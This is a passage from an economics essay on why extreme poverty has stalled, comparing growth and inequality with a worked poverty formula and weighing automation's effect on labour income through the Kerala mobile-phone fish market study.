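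Extreme poverty has barely fallen since 2019. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that by 2030, 87 percent of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa or in places affected by conflict or weak government. Phones, solar panels and other goods have become much cheaper worldwide in recent years, including in many of these places, so cheap technology has not been enough to keep extreme poverty falling.

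The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption worldwide has risen by about 70 percent since 1990, from $13 to $22 a day, while consumption among the extremely poor has risen by only 10 percent, from $1.80 to $1.95. This comparison is less informative than it looks because anyone whose consumption rises above $3.00 leaves the group, so the group's average can never exceed that amount, however many people escape extreme poverty. It is more worrying that average consumption among the extremely poor has fallen over the past decade.

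### How much growth matters, and how much inequality

Poor people's incomes have generally grown along with everyone else's. *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor* (Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay, 2016) covers 118 countries over about four decades. On average, the incomes of the poorest fifth, and of the next poorest fifth, grew at the same rate as average income. These groups' shares of total income rose in some cases and fell in others, but the changes were usually small and had no consistent relationship with growth. Such growth reduces absolute poverty but leaves relative poverty unchanged, much as happened in the United States.

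Bergstrom (2020), in *The Role of Inequality for Poverty Reduction*, found that growth in average income explains most past changes in poverty. But Bergstrom also found that in most countries, a 1 percent reduction in inequality would reduce poverty more than a 1 percent rise in average income. Income growth still explains more of the past changes because average income has usually changed much more than inequality.

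A standard formula shows how. Economists often assume that the logarithms of people's incomes follow a bell curve. The poverty rate is then

*H* = Φ(ln(*z*/*μ*)/*σ* + *σ*/2)

Here *z* is the poverty line, *μ* is average income and *σ* measures how unequal incomes are. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table uses a poverty line of $3 a day and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income).

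| | Average income per day | Gini coefficient | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6.00 | 0.40 | 28.6% |
| Income 10% higher | $6.60 | 0.40 | 24.4% |
| Inequality 10% lower | $6.00 | 0.36 | 23.7% |
| Income twice as high | $12.00 | 0.40 | 6.7% |

A 10 percent cut in inequality reduces poverty slightly more than a 10 percent rise in income. But average income can double within a generation, while inequality rarely changes that much. To reduce poverty to 6.7 percent without growth, this country would need a Gini coefficient of about 0.23, lower than in almost any country today.

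Redistribution appears to have had little effect on poverty in the historical record, partly because governments have seldom redistributed enough to change inequality very much. The record also can't show what would happen if automation made incomes far more unequal. If average income in the example doubled while the Gini coefficient rose from 0.40 to 0.60, the poverty rate would be almost unchanged, at about 28 percent.

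### Growth that came through earnings

In most of these countries, poor people benefited from growth because they earned more from their work. Factories hired them, or better seeds and roads made their farms more productive. *Understanding Changes in Poverty* (Inchauste and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank study of 16 countries where poverty had fallen, found that higher income from work was the main cause in most of them.

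Cheaper goods also helped reduce poverty, since halving prices raises a worker's real income as much as doubling the worker's pay. But in both cases the worker still has a job, so this record provides little evidence about an economy in which work earns almost nothing.

Nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their own skills and labour, according to the World Bank's flagship report. Adults in these households are almost as likely to have work as other adults, but they earn far less. The Bank estimates that raising their earnings towards those of comparable workers who aren't poor could cut poverty by nearly half, while closing gaps in employment would cut extreme poverty by a fifth. If automation made labour less valuable, it would reduce the value of the only productive asset these households have.

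Many of the world's poorest people are farmers, who earn less from their crops when food gets cheaper. Suppose a family eats some of the rice it grows and sells the rest for $2 a day. It spends $1 on manufactured goods such as clothes and tools, and $1 on school fees, medical treatment and rent for its land. If replicators made both rice and manufactured goods 90 percent cheaper, the family would earn 20 cents from its rice. The same goods would cost 10 cents, leaving 10 cents for services and land that still cost $1. A city family that buys its rice and keeps its wages would be much better off.

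### Mobile phones and fish markets in Kerala

Cheap technology can help poor sellers and poor buyers at the same time. In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) studied fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, who sold sardines at beach markets. Fish spoil quickly and fuel is expensive, so a boat could usually visit only one market a day. While at sea, the crew could not find out prices at other markets. One morning in January 1997, 11 boats at Badagara had no buyers for their fish, while 27 buyers at two beaches about 15 kilometres away were going home without any.

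Phone companies extended coverage to three regions of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2000. Their signal reached far enough out to sea for crews to call several markets before choosing where to land. Because coverage was staggered, Jensen could compare markets that had phones with markets that did not yet have them.

Before they had phones, fishermen threw away 5 to 8 percent of their catch. Afterwards they wasted almost none, and prices became nearly the same across beaches. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent, and the price consumers paid fell by about 4 percent.

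Phones could benefit both fishing crews and buyers. Suppose a crew spends $70 to catch 100 kilograms of fish, sells 94 kilograms at $1 per kilogram and throws the rest away. Its profit is $24. With a phone, the crew sells all 100 kilograms at 96 cents per kilogram, and its profit rises to $26. Buyers get 6 percent more fish at a lower price.

This gain came without any tax or transfer, and sardines were an everyday food for poor families, so Kerala is a good example of what the optimists have in mind. But the phones made the fishermen's work more valuable, whereas a machine that produced sardines would have helped buyers and put the fishermen out of work.

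The benefits also probably varied by place. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell later interviewed fishermen in Kerala and found that many sold their catch through agents who had lent them money for their boats and gear. A fisherman in debt to an agent on one beach was not free to land his catch wherever the price was best, even with a phone.

Phones changed the boat-building trade as well. Jensen and Nolan Miller found in 2018 that fishermen who travelled to more distant markets learned which builders elsewhere made longer-lasting boats. The best builders gained customers and their costs fell, and fishermen got better boats for their money. Many weaker builders went out of business.
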